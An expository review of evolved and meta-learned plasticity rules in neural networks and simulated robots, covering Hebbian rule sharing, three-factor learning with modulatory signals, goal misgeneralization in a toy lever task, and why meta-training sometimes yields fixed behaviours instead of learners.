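Najarro and Risi's controller has five times as many evolved coefficients as weights, which leaves plenty of room to store a particular solution. Palm and colleagues suspected that each synapse's rule encoded specific dynamics for that synapse instead of a general way to learn. In biology, the genome can store far less information than it would take to specify a brain's wiring, and this "genomic bottleneck" might force evolution to find general learning rules. Palm and colleagues predicted that artificial controllers would also generalize better if many synapses shared each rule.

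To test this, they evolved both a limited set of rules and the probability that each synapse used each rule. They prepared five versions of the walking task, including some with damaged or lengthened legs, and planned to evolve controllers on four versions and test them on the fifth.

The shared rules failed on the four bodies used in evolution, so the experiment could not test whether they generalized. With 128 synapses per rule, the robots walked average distances between −9 and 15 on those bodies, compared with 741 to 1,102 when every synapse had its own rule. They did no better on the standard body with 32, 64 or 256 synapses per rule, or with one rule for the whole network. Shared rules also failed on car racing.

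Palm and colleagues traced the problem to the outer loop. The probabilities barely moved from their starting values, so the synapses kept drawing their rules almost at random. Evolution had to find both the rules and their assignment to synapses, and each was hard to improve until the other was settled. With Adam for the outer loop's updates, the shared rules reached 555 ± 89 on the standard body, still well below the 928 ± 88 of the controller with individual rules. This result suggests that the search was difficult and that the code had no severe bug. The results didn't support the hypothesis, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the bottleneck can't improve the generalization of rules that evolution has failed to find.

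The experiment reproduced Najarro and Risi's main result in new code. On an unfamiliar body with front legs 50 per cent longer, the Hebbian controller with individual rules walked 364 ± 131, compared with 202 ± 174 for fixed weights. However, an LSTM controller, which has fixed weights and a memory, reached 314 ± 115. The gap between the LSTM and the Hebbian controller is small relative to this variation, so the Hebbian controller's advantage over a network without memory may have come largely from having some kind of memory, not specifically from changing its weights.

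Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, got shared rules to work by introducing them gradually. They began with one rule per synapse, repeatedly merged similar rules, and continued evolution with the smaller set. This reduced 12,288 rules to 384 and 61,440 coefficients to 1,920, leaving an average of 32 synapses per rule. Palm and colleagues' robot walked a distance of only 2 ± 12 with the same amount of sharing, so the earlier failure came from the search method and not from sharing itself.

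Pedersen and Risi tested the controllers on 30 unfamiliar variations of the robot's legs. Robustness tended to increase with fewer rules, as Palm and colleagues had predicted. But fixed-weight networks did better on the standard body, and those evolved with noisy inputs were as robust as the Hebbian controllers. Robustness to changes in the legs is therefore poor evidence that a controller learns during its lifetime.

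The reduced set of rules could also store more information about a solution than its number of coefficients suggests. Rebuilding the controller requires knowing which of the 384 rules each synapse uses. Listing this for 12,288 synapses takes up to about 105,000 bits, as much as 3,300 numbers of 32 bits each, which is more than the 1,920 coefficients take. The list also fits only one network, because it assigns rules to particular synapses. In Metz and colleagues' unsupervised rule, every neuron uses the same $\theta$, so the rule can't store a separate instruction for each synapse.

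### Weights that move with the gait

In *Neural Hebbian Plastic Control Network for Adaptive Locomotion*, Haomachai, Charakorn and Manoonpong (2025) examine what these rules do in a robot after the first few steps. They shuffle legs between the robot's left and right sides to investigate whether a Hebbian controller learns to coordinate the legs or only encodes a trajectory for each joint. A controller that has learned coordination should cope with the shuffle better than one that has stored trajectories.

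Dittrich and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question by pausing the plasticity. They evolved ABCD rules for small simulated robots and varied how often the rules changed the weights. In one version, the rules updated the weights at every step using the current activities. In another, they updated the weights every fourth step using activities averaged over the last ten steps.

On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, both versions outperformed evolved networks with fixed weights and no memory. The first earned an average reward of 6,385 and the second 7,394, while the fixed-weight networks earned at most 3,497. The two versions used plasticity differently. With updates at every step, the weights oscillated throughout the run, at the same frequencies as the robot's movements. When Dittrich and colleagues paused the updates, the robot could no longer move properly and its reward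 dropped sharply. With slower, averaged updates, the weights changed quickly at first and then settled, and pausing the updates had little effect.

In the first version, the changing weights were part of the controller, much like a rhythm generator, and the robot didn't use them to find a good set of weights to keep. Dittrich and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, "evolution tunes a co-dynamic system rather than creating a metalearning mechanism". Najarro and Risi's walking robot behaved differently. Its weights needed only 30 to 80 updates to reach values that still worked after the researchers froze them. Dittrich and colleagues list the earlier work as using the same kind of updates as their first version, but the body and network size were different. We can therefore learn about an individual controller by pausing its updates, but not about ABCD rules in general.

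Ferigo, Iacca and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evolving Hebbian Learning Rules in Voxel-based Soft Robots* that "true" learning takes place in their controllers, which move simulated robots made of elastic cubes, because the controllers improve over the robot's lifetime and generalize. Dittrich and colleagues cite the same work as an example of weights that oscillate and generate a pattern instead of learning. Improvement over a lifetime can't settle this disagreement, since a robot that starts with random weights would also improve if its rule only loaded stored weights or started a rhythm. Generalization is better evidence, but Pedersen and Risi's noise-trained networks generalized with fixed weights.

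A rule that keeps cycling through the same weights can't be descending a loss, but it could still have an implicit objective that involves the cycle. For example, if the weights consistently returned to the same cycle after we disturbed them, the rule would be reducing their distance from that cycle.

Dittrich and colleagues ran such a test on the version whose weights settle. They hung a 50-kilogram pendulum in the half-cheetah's path, an obstacle it had never encountered during evolution. The collision disrupted the gait and changed the weights, but the robot recovered and the weights returned almost exactly to their earlier values. This rule behaves as though it has a target set of weights for this body. The experiment doesn't show whether that set would change appropriately if the body changed.

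Slower updates and longer averaging made the weights more likely to settle, but Dittrich and colleagues defined settling loosely in their main comparison. They counted a run as settled if the average weight change after the first twentieth of the run was less than 90 per cent of the average during that first twentieth. For a simulated Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, they lowered this threshold to 40 per cent. Of 60 evolutionary runs, 47 produced steady walking. The weights oscillated in all 22 successful runs with updates at every step and in 16 of the 25 with slower, averaged updates.

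Dittrich and colleagues also repeated the leg-damage test on a simulated ant. They trained controllers on the standard body and on bodies with either front leg shortened, then tested them with a shortened rear leg. A fixed-weight controller trained with PPO did significantly better on the familiar bodies, while the Hebbian controllers did better on the unfamiliar ones. The weights of all the Hebbian controllers oscillated, even with slower, averaged updates. Dittrich and colleagues suggest that the oscillation may help the robot adapt. The comparison can't confirm this, because the Hebbian and fixed-weight controllers were also trained differently, and because it left out evolved fixed-weight networks trained with noisy inputs. Such networks had matched the Hebbian controllers in Pedersen and Risi's test.

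## Plasticity gated by a learned modulatory signal

A robot whose weights change only with its own activity can't respond when people change its reward. Many plasticity rules therefore add a signal that controls when, how much and in which direction the weights change. If that signal is the reward, people can change what the robot learns by rewarding something else. But some networks compute the signal themselves, and what the signal tracks then depends on meta-training.

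### A trace and a signal

Suppose an animal turns left in a maze and finds food a little later. As Frémaux and Gerstner (2016) explain in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, Hebb's rule strengthens the connections between the neurons that represent the junction and those that produce the turn, whether or not the turn leads to food. Because the food arrives after this activity has ended, a rule that takes the food into account also needs some record of the activity at each connection.

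A three-factor rule keeps such a record, called an eligibility trace, and multiplies it by a modulatory signal $m_t$:

$$e_{t+1}=\lambda\,e_t+x_t\,y_t,\qquad \Delta w_t=\eta\,m_t\,e_t$$

The three factors are the sender's activity $x$, the receiver's activity $y$, and $m$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how long the trace $e$ lasts. With $\lambda=0.9$, a trace of 1 falls to 0.59 after five steps. If $\eta=0.1$ and $m=1$ at that moment, the weight rises by 0.059. If $m=-1$, it falls by the same amount, and if $m=0$, it doesn't change.

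### Reward, and reward minus expectation

The simplest choice is to make $m$ the reward, but with a Hebbian trace this can strengthen a worse response more than a better one. Suppose an agent chooses response A on 80 per cent of trials and receives a reward of 0.5 each time, and chooses response B on the other 20 per cent and receives 1. The trace is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other, so on average A's weight grows in proportion to $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ per trial and B's in proportion to $0.2\times1=0.2$. A's weight grows faster because the agent chooses A more often.

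Subtracting the expected reward fixes this. The average reward is 0.6, so $m$ is −0.1 after A and 0.4 after B. A's weight now changes in proportion to −0.08 and B's in proportion to 0.08. In general, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[m\,e]=\mathrm{Cov}(m,e)+\mathbb{E}[m]\,\mathbb{E}[e]$$

The covariance is positive for connections whose activity tends to precede a high $m$. The other term strengthens or weakens connections just for being active, and it is zero when the mean of $m$ is zero.

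Frémaux and Gerstner describe evidence that brief bursts of dopamine signal actual reward minus predicted reward. Dopamine also responds to novelty, so they warn against equating one chemical with one quantity. *SpikeAEC* (2026), a controller for mobile robots, uses a similar signal. The component that predicts future reward learns by a three-factor rule in which $m$ is its own prediction error.

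Another solution is to change the trace. Node perturbation adds small random disturbances $\xi$ to the neurons' activity and uses $\xi x$ in place of $yx$. For a neuron with output $wx+\xi$, where $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w]=\eta\,x\,\mathbb{E}[R(wx+\xi)\,\xi]\approx\eta\,\sigma^2\,x\,R'(wx)=\eta\,\sigma^2\,\frac{dR}{dw}$$

The rule therefore climbs the reward $R$ on average, even without subtracting an expectation, because the disturbances already average zero.

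### Learning a task withheld from evolution

A plasticity rule that pushes a network toward higher reward does not necessarily make it a good learner, as Miconi (2021) found in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*. Miconi used node perturbation in a recurrent network of 70 neurons, with the reward as the modulatory signal $m$. On each trial, the network received two binary stimuli in sequence, gave a binary answer, and received a reward equal to minus its error. There are 16 such tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to the four pairs of stimuli.

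Miconi withheld two tasks from evolution, judging whether the two stimuli match and judging whether they differ, and used the other 14. Each network had 400 trials to learn one task, and its score was based on its error over the last 100. Evolution strategies used these scores to adjust each connection's starting weight $W$ and plasticity coefficient $\Pi$. The connection's total weight was $W+\Pi P$, and only $P$ changed during the 400 trials.

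After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the matching task from rewards alone. Random networks with uniform plasticity learned little, and they still failed when Miconi gave them one long lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks in place of evolution. Evolved networks without plasticity also failed, even with twice as many neurons and an easier withheld task. Networks with plastic connections among only ten neurons succeeded, though less reliably, so it is unlikely that plasticity helped only by adding a large amount of memory.

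In this design, a person chose the objective that the plasticity rule pursues, and evolution produced networks that could improve on it. The random networks had the right objective but couldn't make progress on it. Evolution could have corrupted the objective by making some coefficients negative, since those connections would then change in the direction that lowers reward. In the run that Miconi describes, the coefficients ranged from 0.0 to 1.83, so evolution changed how fast each connection learned but not the direction.

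The 14 tasks consisted of seven tasks and their negations. For any pair of stimuli, each answer was therefore correct in exactly half of the tasks, so a network that ignored the reward could not do better than chance.

### Networks that compute their own signal

The network can also produce $m$ itself. The reward is then just another input, and the outer loop determines how, if at all, it affects plasticity.

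In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) evolved networks with two types of neuron. Standard neurons pass on activity, while modulatory neurons control the plasticity of the neurons they connect to. Each connection from a neuron $j$ to a neuron $i$ follows the ABCD rule, with the weight change $\Delta w_{ji}$ multiplied by $\tanh(m_i/2)$, where $m_i$ is the total modulatory input to neuron $i$. The rule keeps no trace of past activity, so the weight change depends only on current activity.

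The networks controlled an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward of 1.0 at one end and 0.2 at the other. Each lifetime had 100 trials, and in each trial the agent had to collect a reward and return home. The large reward moved after about 50 trials, so the agent had to abandon what it had learned and explore again. A harder maze had two successive turns and four ends, with 200 trials per lifetime. Soltoggio and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each of three types of network: fixed weights, plasticity that was always on, and plasticity under modulatory control.

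Plastic networks did far better than fixed ones. Modulation added little in the simple maze but much more in the double maze, where modulated networks came close to the maximum average reward of 195.2. When Soltoggio and colleagues switched off modulation in successful networks, the agents could still move along corridors and turn at junctions, but most turned only one way and none could learn where the large reward was.

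One network that solved the double maze shows how much $m$ can contribute. It had evolved $A=B=D=0$, $C=-0.38$ and $\eta=-94.6$, which makes the rule

$$\Delta w_{ji}\approx 35.9\;y_i\tanh(m_i/2)$$

The update no longer depends on the sending neuron's activity, so all the plastic connections into a neuron change by the same amount. The neuron's own output and the modulatory signal $m_i$ determine whether the weights increase or decrease. The network learned without the Hebbian product of sender and receiver activity.

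Evolution had only worked for small modulated networks. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) trained larger ones by gradient descent, which is possible because the plasticity rule is differentiable. Each connection has a fixed weight plus a plastic part multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$. At each step, the network outputs a signal $m$ that controls the plastic part. They tested two versions, one in which $m$ scales the current Hebbian update and one with an eligibility trace.

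In one task, the network had to discover which of four random 20-bit cues was the target. It repeatedly saw two cues, indicated whether the target was among them, and received a reward of 1 or −1. Networks with either kind of modulation learned the task, while plastic networks without modulation and networks with fixed weights failed. When the four cues were simple and never changed, plastic networks without modulation could learn the task, though more slowly. Modulation may therefore help mainly when a network has to memorize complex new cues along with their rewards.

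Modulation also helped with next-word prediction, a task with no reward input. Miconi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word a higher probability. An ordinary LSTM scored 104.26, one with unmodulated plasticity 103.80, and one with modulation and a trace 102.48. The gains are small, but they show that a useful $m$ need not represent reward.

### What the signal represents

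The sign of $m$ does not reliably indicate whether an outcome was good or bad. Miconi and colleagues plotted $m$ for several networks that had mastered the cue task and found that it reacted to reward differently in each. One network tended to produce a negative $m$ after a positive reward, and another did the opposite.

Both can work because two sign changes cancel in the equations. Reversing the sign of $m$ at every step reverses the plastic part of each connection. If we also reverse the sign of every $\alpha$, the product of $\alpha$ and the plastic part is unchanged, so the network behaves identically. The sign of $m$ can therefore be interpreted only together with the $\alpha$ coefficients.

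The signal can also serve different functions at different times. Miconi and Kay (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, trained networks to learn the order of up to nine random items. In each of the first 20 trials, the network saw two items adjacent in the order and received a reward for choosing the higher-ranked one. In ten further trials it had to compare any two items, and it could usually rank pairs it had never seen together.

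Miconi and Kay cleared the network's activity between trials, so only the plastic weights could carry information forward. Their preprint, *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2023), traces the four steps of a trial in one of the more successful networks:

1. The two items appear, and the input weights effectively subtract one from the other.
2. The network chooses an item. Its activity also contains recoded versions of both items and of others that it has previously seen paired with them.
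3. The reward arrives, but $m$ doesn't depend on it. Early in the episode $m$ is always negative, and the resulting weight change links the two items so that either can later reactivate the other.
4. During a short delay, $m$ does depend on the reward. It is strongly negative after an error, and positive or close to zero after a correct choice. The weight change moves all the reactivated items up or down a scale that represents rank.

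At step 3, $m$ organizes memory and is not a measure of success, though it is closer to one at step 4.

This method lets the network revise the rank of items it isn't being shown. After learning the orders ABCD and EFGH separately, and then being shown D and E together four times, it could rank items across the two lists. Two of the 30 training runs produced a simpler method, in which $m$ followed the reward at step 3 and only the items being shown changed rank. Those networks could compare unfamiliar pairs within a list but could not join two lists.

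In a control experiment, Miconi and Kay never showed the linking pair. The network then did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E, because E was at the top of its list and C was near the bottom of the other. A score this far below chance shows that the network was still applying what it had learned and hadn't broken down. Its answers were reasonable guesses, since it had no information about which list came first.

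### Two lights and two levers

A self-generated signal could also make a network learn the wrong thing. Imagine an agent that chooses between two levers on each trial. After its choice, a green or a red light comes on, and it receives a reward $r$ of 1 or −1. Let $c$ be 1 for green and −1 for red. In meta-training, green always accompanies a reward of 1 and red a reward of −1. The network computes

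$$m=a\,r+(1-a)\,c$$

where meta-training sets $a$ between 0 and 1. Since $c=r$ on every trial, all values of $a$ produce the same $m$ and the same score, and the outer loop has no reason to prefer one.

Each lever has one plastic weight, and the trace is 1 for the lever the agent pulled and 0 for the other. The pulled lever's weight changes by $0.5\,m$. If $D$ is the right lever's weight minus the left's, the agent pulls the right lever with probability $1/(1+e^{-D})$.

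Suppose only the right lever gives a reward. Pulling it sets $m=1$ and raises its weight by 0.5, while pulling the left lever sets $m=-1$ and lowers the left lever's weight by 0.5. Either way, $D$ grows by 0.5 per trial. If the weights start equal, $D$ reaches 5 after ten trials, and the agent then chooses correctly 99.3 per cent of the time.

Now we reverse the lights, so that green follows a reward of −1. This makes $m=(2a-1)\,r$. The table shows how often the agent chooses correctly after ten trials, starting from equal weights.

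| Share of reward in $m$ ($a$) | Lights as in meta-training | Lights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 4.7% |
| 0 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At $a=0.5$ the reward and the light cancel, so the agent stops learning, which is a capability failure. At $a=0.2$ it learns steadily and ends up turning on the green light in 95.3 per cent of trials. This is goal misgeneralization, because the plasticity still works but strengthens the wrong response.

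In this example, the updates favour whichever lever produces the higher $m$, so the rule's implicit objective at $a=0.2$ is one part reward and four parts green light. This interpretation holds only if the agent's choice affects $m$, the trace records the choice, and a higher $m$ strengthens that choice. Miconi and Kay's step 3 doesn't meet the first condition, because $m$ there is the same whatever the network chooses.

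### When changing the reward changes the aim

People can redirect a three-factor rule by changing the reward if the reward reaches the network and still controls $m$ in the new situation. Miconi's 2021 networks meet this condition by design. If a network computes its own $m$, we have to test whether it does, and an ordinary reversal test can mislead. If we move the reward to the left lever and the green light moves with it, agents with every value of $a$ learn to pull the left lever, so even the agent that follows only the light seems to follow the reward.

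The plasticity must also still be active when the reward changes. Soltoggio and colleagues moved the large reward during each lifetime, so evolution favoured networks that could relearn. In Miconi and colleagues' cue task, the target never changed within an episode, and the network received the elapsed time as an input. It could have learned to shut off plasticity after finding the target. Such a network would fail to adapt if the target later changed, but this would be a lack of competence and wouldn't show that it preferred the old target.

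A signal that depends on reward can still encode assumptions about the reward's size. The rewards in Soltoggio and colleagues' mazes were always 0.2 and 1.0, so an $m$ that treated anything above 0.6 as success would have worked well. With rewards of 1 and 2, a network with that threshold might keep returning to whichever it found first. A network that compared each reward with a running average would be more likely to keep exploring.

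None of these studies separated the reward from a cue that had accompanied it and checked which one $m$ followed. Soltoggio and colleagues showed that learning depended on modulation by switching it off, but they left the relation between $m$ and reward to future work. Miconi and Kay, and Miconi and colleagues, compared $m$ with the reward, but only in tasks where the reward kept its usual meaning.

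Another experiment in *Backpropamine* would suit such a test. An agent searched a maze for an invisible reward, and each time it reached the right square, it received the reward and jumped to a random location. Modulated networks collected more reward than unmodulated ones. Miconi and colleagues note that the agent might detect the jump as well as the reward, so the jump could have the same role as the green light. We could take a trained network, give it the reward at one square without a jump, and make it jump from another square without a reward. If it kept returning to the square with the jump, its plasticity would be following the jump instead of the reward. If it returned to neither, it might need both to learn.

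## When meta-training yields a fixed behaviour instead of a learner

The outer loop scores an agent's behaviour during its lifetime, regardless of how the agent acquired it. If one built-in behaviour suits every task in meta-training, an agent that starts with it will score at least as well as an agent that has to learn it. Plastic weights don't guarantee learning, since an ABCD rule can load a stored network. Whether meta-training produces a learner therefore depends largely on how the tasks vary.

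### Rules evolved on one task and on twenty

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, evolved update rules for networks with a single layer of weights. A rule could use the input $a$, the network's output $o$, the correct output $t$ and the current weight $w$, and every connection used the same rule:

$$\Delta w=k_0\,(k_1w+k_2a+k_3o+k_4t+k_5wa+k_6wo+k_7wt+k_8ao+k_9at+k_{10}ot)$$

Chalmers encoded each rule in 35 bits, with five for the scale $k_0$ and three for each of the other coefficients, which could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. Evolution started from 40 random bit strings and ran for 1,000 generations. In each generation, Chalmers tested every rule on 20 yes-or-no tasks. The network for each task began with random weights and went through the examples ten times. Its score was 100 per cent minus its average error, so a network that learned nothing scored about 50 per cent.

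In two of ten runs, evolution rediscovered the delta rule, $\Delta w=\eta\,a\,(t-o)$, a standard hand-designed rule that changes weights in proportion to the error. With $\eta=4$ it scored 98.0 per cent. With $\eta=1$ it scored only 89.6, because it learned more slowly and had just ten passes through the examples. Chalmers acknowledges choosing a form for the rules that he knew could express the delta rule. The search space still contained about 34 billion bit strings, most of which he expected to be useless.

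To see whether the evolved rules generalised, Chalmers tested them on ten tasks he had not used to evolve them. The best rules from the ten runs averaged 92.3 per cent on the tasks used in evolution and 91.9 per cent on the new ones. When he evolved rules on a single task, they averaged 89.7 per cent on that task but only 53 per cent on new ones, barely better than guessing. The gap nearly closed when he used about ten tasks in evolution. A single-layer network can solve all of the tasks he used, so the rules were general only within that family.

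One can easily construct a rule that succeeds on one task without learning it. One of Chalmers' tasks is to recognize a single pattern out of twelve. The rule $\Delta w=-a$ does not use the correct answers. It lowers the weights until the network always answers no, which is right for eleven of the twelve patterns, a score of 91.7 per cent. On the seven other tasks in Chalmers' printed examples, always answering no would score 48.8 per cent on average. These figures are close to the ones he measured, although the rules that evolved in his experiment may have worked differently.

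The weights change under such a rule, and the network's performance improves over its lifetime. Chalmers suggests regarding this as the development of an innate ability rather than as learning. The information about the task is already in the rule, and the examples only trigger its use.

### A pattern in the order of events

More tasks don't help if a simple behaviour suits all of them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who simulate evolution, gives an example from an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. They evolved networks with neuromodulated plasticity to learn which objects were food and which were poison. An agent met each object several times and received a reward or punishment for eating it. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible each generation so that agents couldn't inherit the answers.

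Some networks scored highly even though they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, including the information needed to tell the objects apart. The objects always alternated, food and then poison. The networks used their most recent reward to track their position in this sequence and ate every second object.

The experimenters had varied which objects were edible but not the order in which food and poison appeared. They solved the problem by randomizing the order, which makes alternation right only half the time. Testing the networks on new objects wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they would have done just as well as long as food and poison still alternated.

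Alternation also doesn't fit neatly into either kind of failure, but it is closer to a capability failure, in which the missing capability is learning. In a random sequence, such a network would keep alternating, which could look like the competent pursuit of something other than food. But its behaviour wouldn't bring about any particular outcome more reliably over time, so the network wouldn't be learning to achieve some other objective.

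### Switching between stored answers

An agent can also respond to feedback without being able to learn anything new. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved plastic networks, warns that evolution may produce only a switch between a few built-in behaviours, such as turning left or right in a T-shaped maze. It credits Mouret and Tonelli with distinguishing such switches from general learning.

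Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, measured how well plastic networks could learn tasks they had not faced during evolution. An agent saw one of four lights, chose one of four actions, and then received a positive or negative reward. Each light had one correct action, so there were $4^4=256$ possible sets of answers. The networks evolved on between one and seven of these sets and were then tested on all 256.

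If evolution uses only one set, a network can score well with all four answers wired in. Averaged over all 256 sets, the same wiring would give the right action for only a quarter of the lights. If evolution uses two sets chosen at random, fixed wiring gets about 62.5 per cent of the answers right, because it can match one set fully and will match the other on one light in four by chance. A network that switches between them could still score almost perfectly by storing both sets, trying one, and changing to the other after a punishment. On a third set, it would get about a quarter of the answers right.

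One reason to expect variety to favour learning is that a switch needs to store more as evolution uses more sets, while a general learning rule stays the same size. Tonelli and Mouret found that when each gene directly specified part of the network, success on all 256 sets rose roughly in proportion to the number used in evolution.

They also tried two encodings in which a short description generates a larger, more regular network. The more restrictive one puts neurons in groups and treats every neuron in a group the same way. With this encoding, networks evolved on two sets of answers learned about as well as networks evolved on six sets with the direct encoding. This is probably because a network built this way has little room to store a different answer for each light, so learning from the reward is the easier solution. Palm and colleagues later had a similar idea when they tried to make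 many synapses share each Hebbian rule.

Restricting what evolution can store can therefore partly replace task variety. The encodings differ in other ways too, but within encodings, networks with more symmetry also usually learned more of the 256 sets. Symmetry was neither necessary nor sufficient, however. The best directly encoded network evolved on six sets had little symmetry and still scored 0.99 out of 1, while some regular networks learned poorly.

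### When learning costs more than it gains

In these experiments, fixed behaviours succeeded because the tasks had too much in common. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) shows that a fixed behaviour can also be optimal when tasks differ in ways that matter, if an agent can't learn about the differences quickly enough.

The simplest agent chooses between two levers $T$ times per lifetime. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0. The risky lever gives an average reward of $\mu$, which is constant within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual rewards vary around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. Increasing $\sigma_p$ makes the tasks more diverse, and increasing $\sigma_l$ makes each task slower to learn.

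In the model, the agent first pulls the risky lever $n$ times and observes an average reward $\bar r$. It then estimates $\mu$ by combining this average with what is typical across lifetimes:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{-1/\sigma_p^2+n\,\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+n/\sigma_l^2}$$

If the estimate is positive, the agent uses the risky lever for the rest of its life, and otherwise the safe one. Its expected total reward is

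$$R(n)=-n+(T-n)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mu\;p(\hat\mu>0)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss from exploring, which is 1 per trial of the risky lever. The second is the agent's gain from using the risky lever in its remaining pulls when that seems worthwhile.

If $\sigma_p=0.3$ and $T=100$, the risky lever is better in only about 0.04 per cent of lifetimes. Even if one pull revealed $\mu$ exactly, it would lower the expected immediate reward by 1 and raise the expected later reward by only about 0.003, so the agent should never explore.

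If $\sigma_p=1$, the risky lever is better in 16 per cent of lifetimes. With little noise, $\sigma_l=0.5$, an agent with 100 pulls should try the risky lever once, for an expected total of 4.9. With more noise, $\sigma_l=2$, the agent should never try it, even though the tasks are just as diverse. With the same noise but 1,000 pulls, the agent should try it 17 times, for an expected total of 42.3.

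The change from not learning to learning is abrupt. With $\sigma_p=1$ and $\sigma_l=2$, the best number of trials is zero for a lifetime of 163 pulls and four for a lifetime of 164. The table shows the expected total for a lifetime of 164 pulls.

| Trials of the risky lever | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.68 |
| 2 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −0.06 |

One trial is worse than none because it gives up 1 unit of reward but rarely provides enough evidence to change the agent's choice. If the outer loop makes only small changes and starts with an agent that never explores, it would have to pass through worse agents to reach the best one. The exact boundary depends on the assumption that the agent decides in advance how often to explore. An agent that could stop after a few bad rewards would lose less reward by exploring.

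Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on these tasks with RL², so any learning during a lifetime took place in the networks' activations. The networks received their last action, their last reward and the time as inputs. Their behaviour followed the theory closely. Some learned which lever was better, while others always chose the safe one, and longer lifetimes made learning more common. The internal state of a network that learned settled in one of two places, depending on which lever was better, whereas the state of one that didn't learn seemed to settle in the same place regardless.

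Near the boundary, the same meta-training could produce either kind of network. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on one task distribution for which learning was slightly better, changing only the initial conditions. Some never tried the risky lever, while the others explored and learned. Farther from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted a similar strategy. Averaging over networks can hide such a split, so Lange and Sprekeler advise caution when interpreting pooled results.

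### Short lives in a grid world

A second experiment shows how a fixed behaviour can resemble a preference. An agent moved around a 6 by 6 grid containing three invisible rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven, but neither moved during a lifetime. Each time the agent reached a reward, it returned to its starting corner and could set out again.

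Agents that Lange and Sprekeler trained on short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. Agents with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one. Once they found the large reward, they took a shorter route back to it. Near the end of their lives, they went to the small reward if the large one was too far away to reach in time.

Given 100 steps, agents trained on short lifetimes did worse than agents trained on longer ones. Meta-training never separated the small reward from its location, so the short-lifetime agents may have had only a fixed route, though an observer might conclude that they preferred the small reward. We could test this by moving the reward. An agent with a fixed route would keep walking to the empty square, whereas an agent that pursued the reward itself and could search would start looking elsewhere.

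Short runs favoured learning rates that were too low in Wu and colleagues' experiments, and Lange and Sprekeler found that short lifetimes can remove learning altogether. They point out that someone who wants a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, has a reason to meta-train it on short lifetimes, but that these also favour robots that don't adapt.

### Which kinds of variety favour learning

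The outer loop has a reason to select a learner only if learning gives a higher average score than any fixed behaviour. If $S$ is the score over a whole lifetime, including the cost of mistakes made while learning, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S(\text{learner},\tau)\big]>\max_{b}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[S(b,\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a task and $b$ is any behaviour that doesn't learn what the designers intended. This includes constant answers, alternation and switches between stored answers, as well as fixed routes. The condition isn't sufficient, because the search can still get stuck at a fixed behaviour, as some of the 1,000 networks did.

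The number of tasks matters less than whether they require conflicting behaviour. A million lever tasks with $\sigma_p=0.3$ would still favour always choosing the safe lever. Miconi's 14 tasks were enough to rule out constant answers because they came in opposing pairs.

Designers also have to vary anything that could serve as a shortcut, such as the order of events, because whatever stays the same in every task can become part of the fixed behaviour. This applies even to VeLO's broad task set, where every optimizee started with random weights. Some of these built-in assumptions are useful, since an agent that had to learn everything from scratch would waste much of its lifetime.

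Finally, lifetimes have to be long enough to make learning worthwhile. *Born to Learn* suggests testing agents in rich environments with many uncertain and random events, although this takes more computation. In Lange and Sprekeler's model, however, more noise without longer lifetimes makes learning less worthwhile, so someone who adds randomness to encourage learning may also need to lengthen the lifetimes.

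### Different learners from the same tasks

Even when tasks rule out every fixed behaviour, they may not determine which learner emerges. Chalmers' rules show this clearly because we can read their formulas. In three of his ten runs, evolution ended with the same rule, which wasn't the delta rule. For an input that is switched on, so that $a=1$, it becomes

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}0.25\,(7-6o) & \text{if the answer is yes } (t=1)\\[2pt]-0.25\,(1+4o) & \text{if the answer is no } (t=0)\end{cases}$$

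The delta rule leaves the weight alone when the output is already correct, but this rule still adds 0.25 after every yes and subtracts 0.25 after every no. The weight therefore partly reflects how often the input has accompanied each answer. The rule scored between 92.9 and 94.3 per cent during evolution, so it learned most of the tasks well.

The count can outweigh a rare exception. Suppose a task has one input and a bias unit (an extra input that is always on). In eleven of twelve examples, the input is off and the answer is yes. In the last, the input is on and the answer is no. If both weights start at zero, after ten passes the rule outputs 0.998 for the exception, a confident yes, while the delta rule with $\eta=4$ outputs less than 0.1. Both rules are learning, but the first keeps strengthening a common association instead of reducing the remaining error, which is what it was selected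 to do.

Rules can also differ when their scores are practically the same. The delta rule scored 98.0 per cent in one run, and in another run this variant scored 98.3:

$$\Delta w=8\,(a-0.5)\,(t-o)$$

Both rules stop changing the weights once the outputs are correct. They differ when an input is off. The delta rule leaves that input's weight unchanged, while the variant changes it by the same amount as the bias unit's weight, but in the opposite direction.

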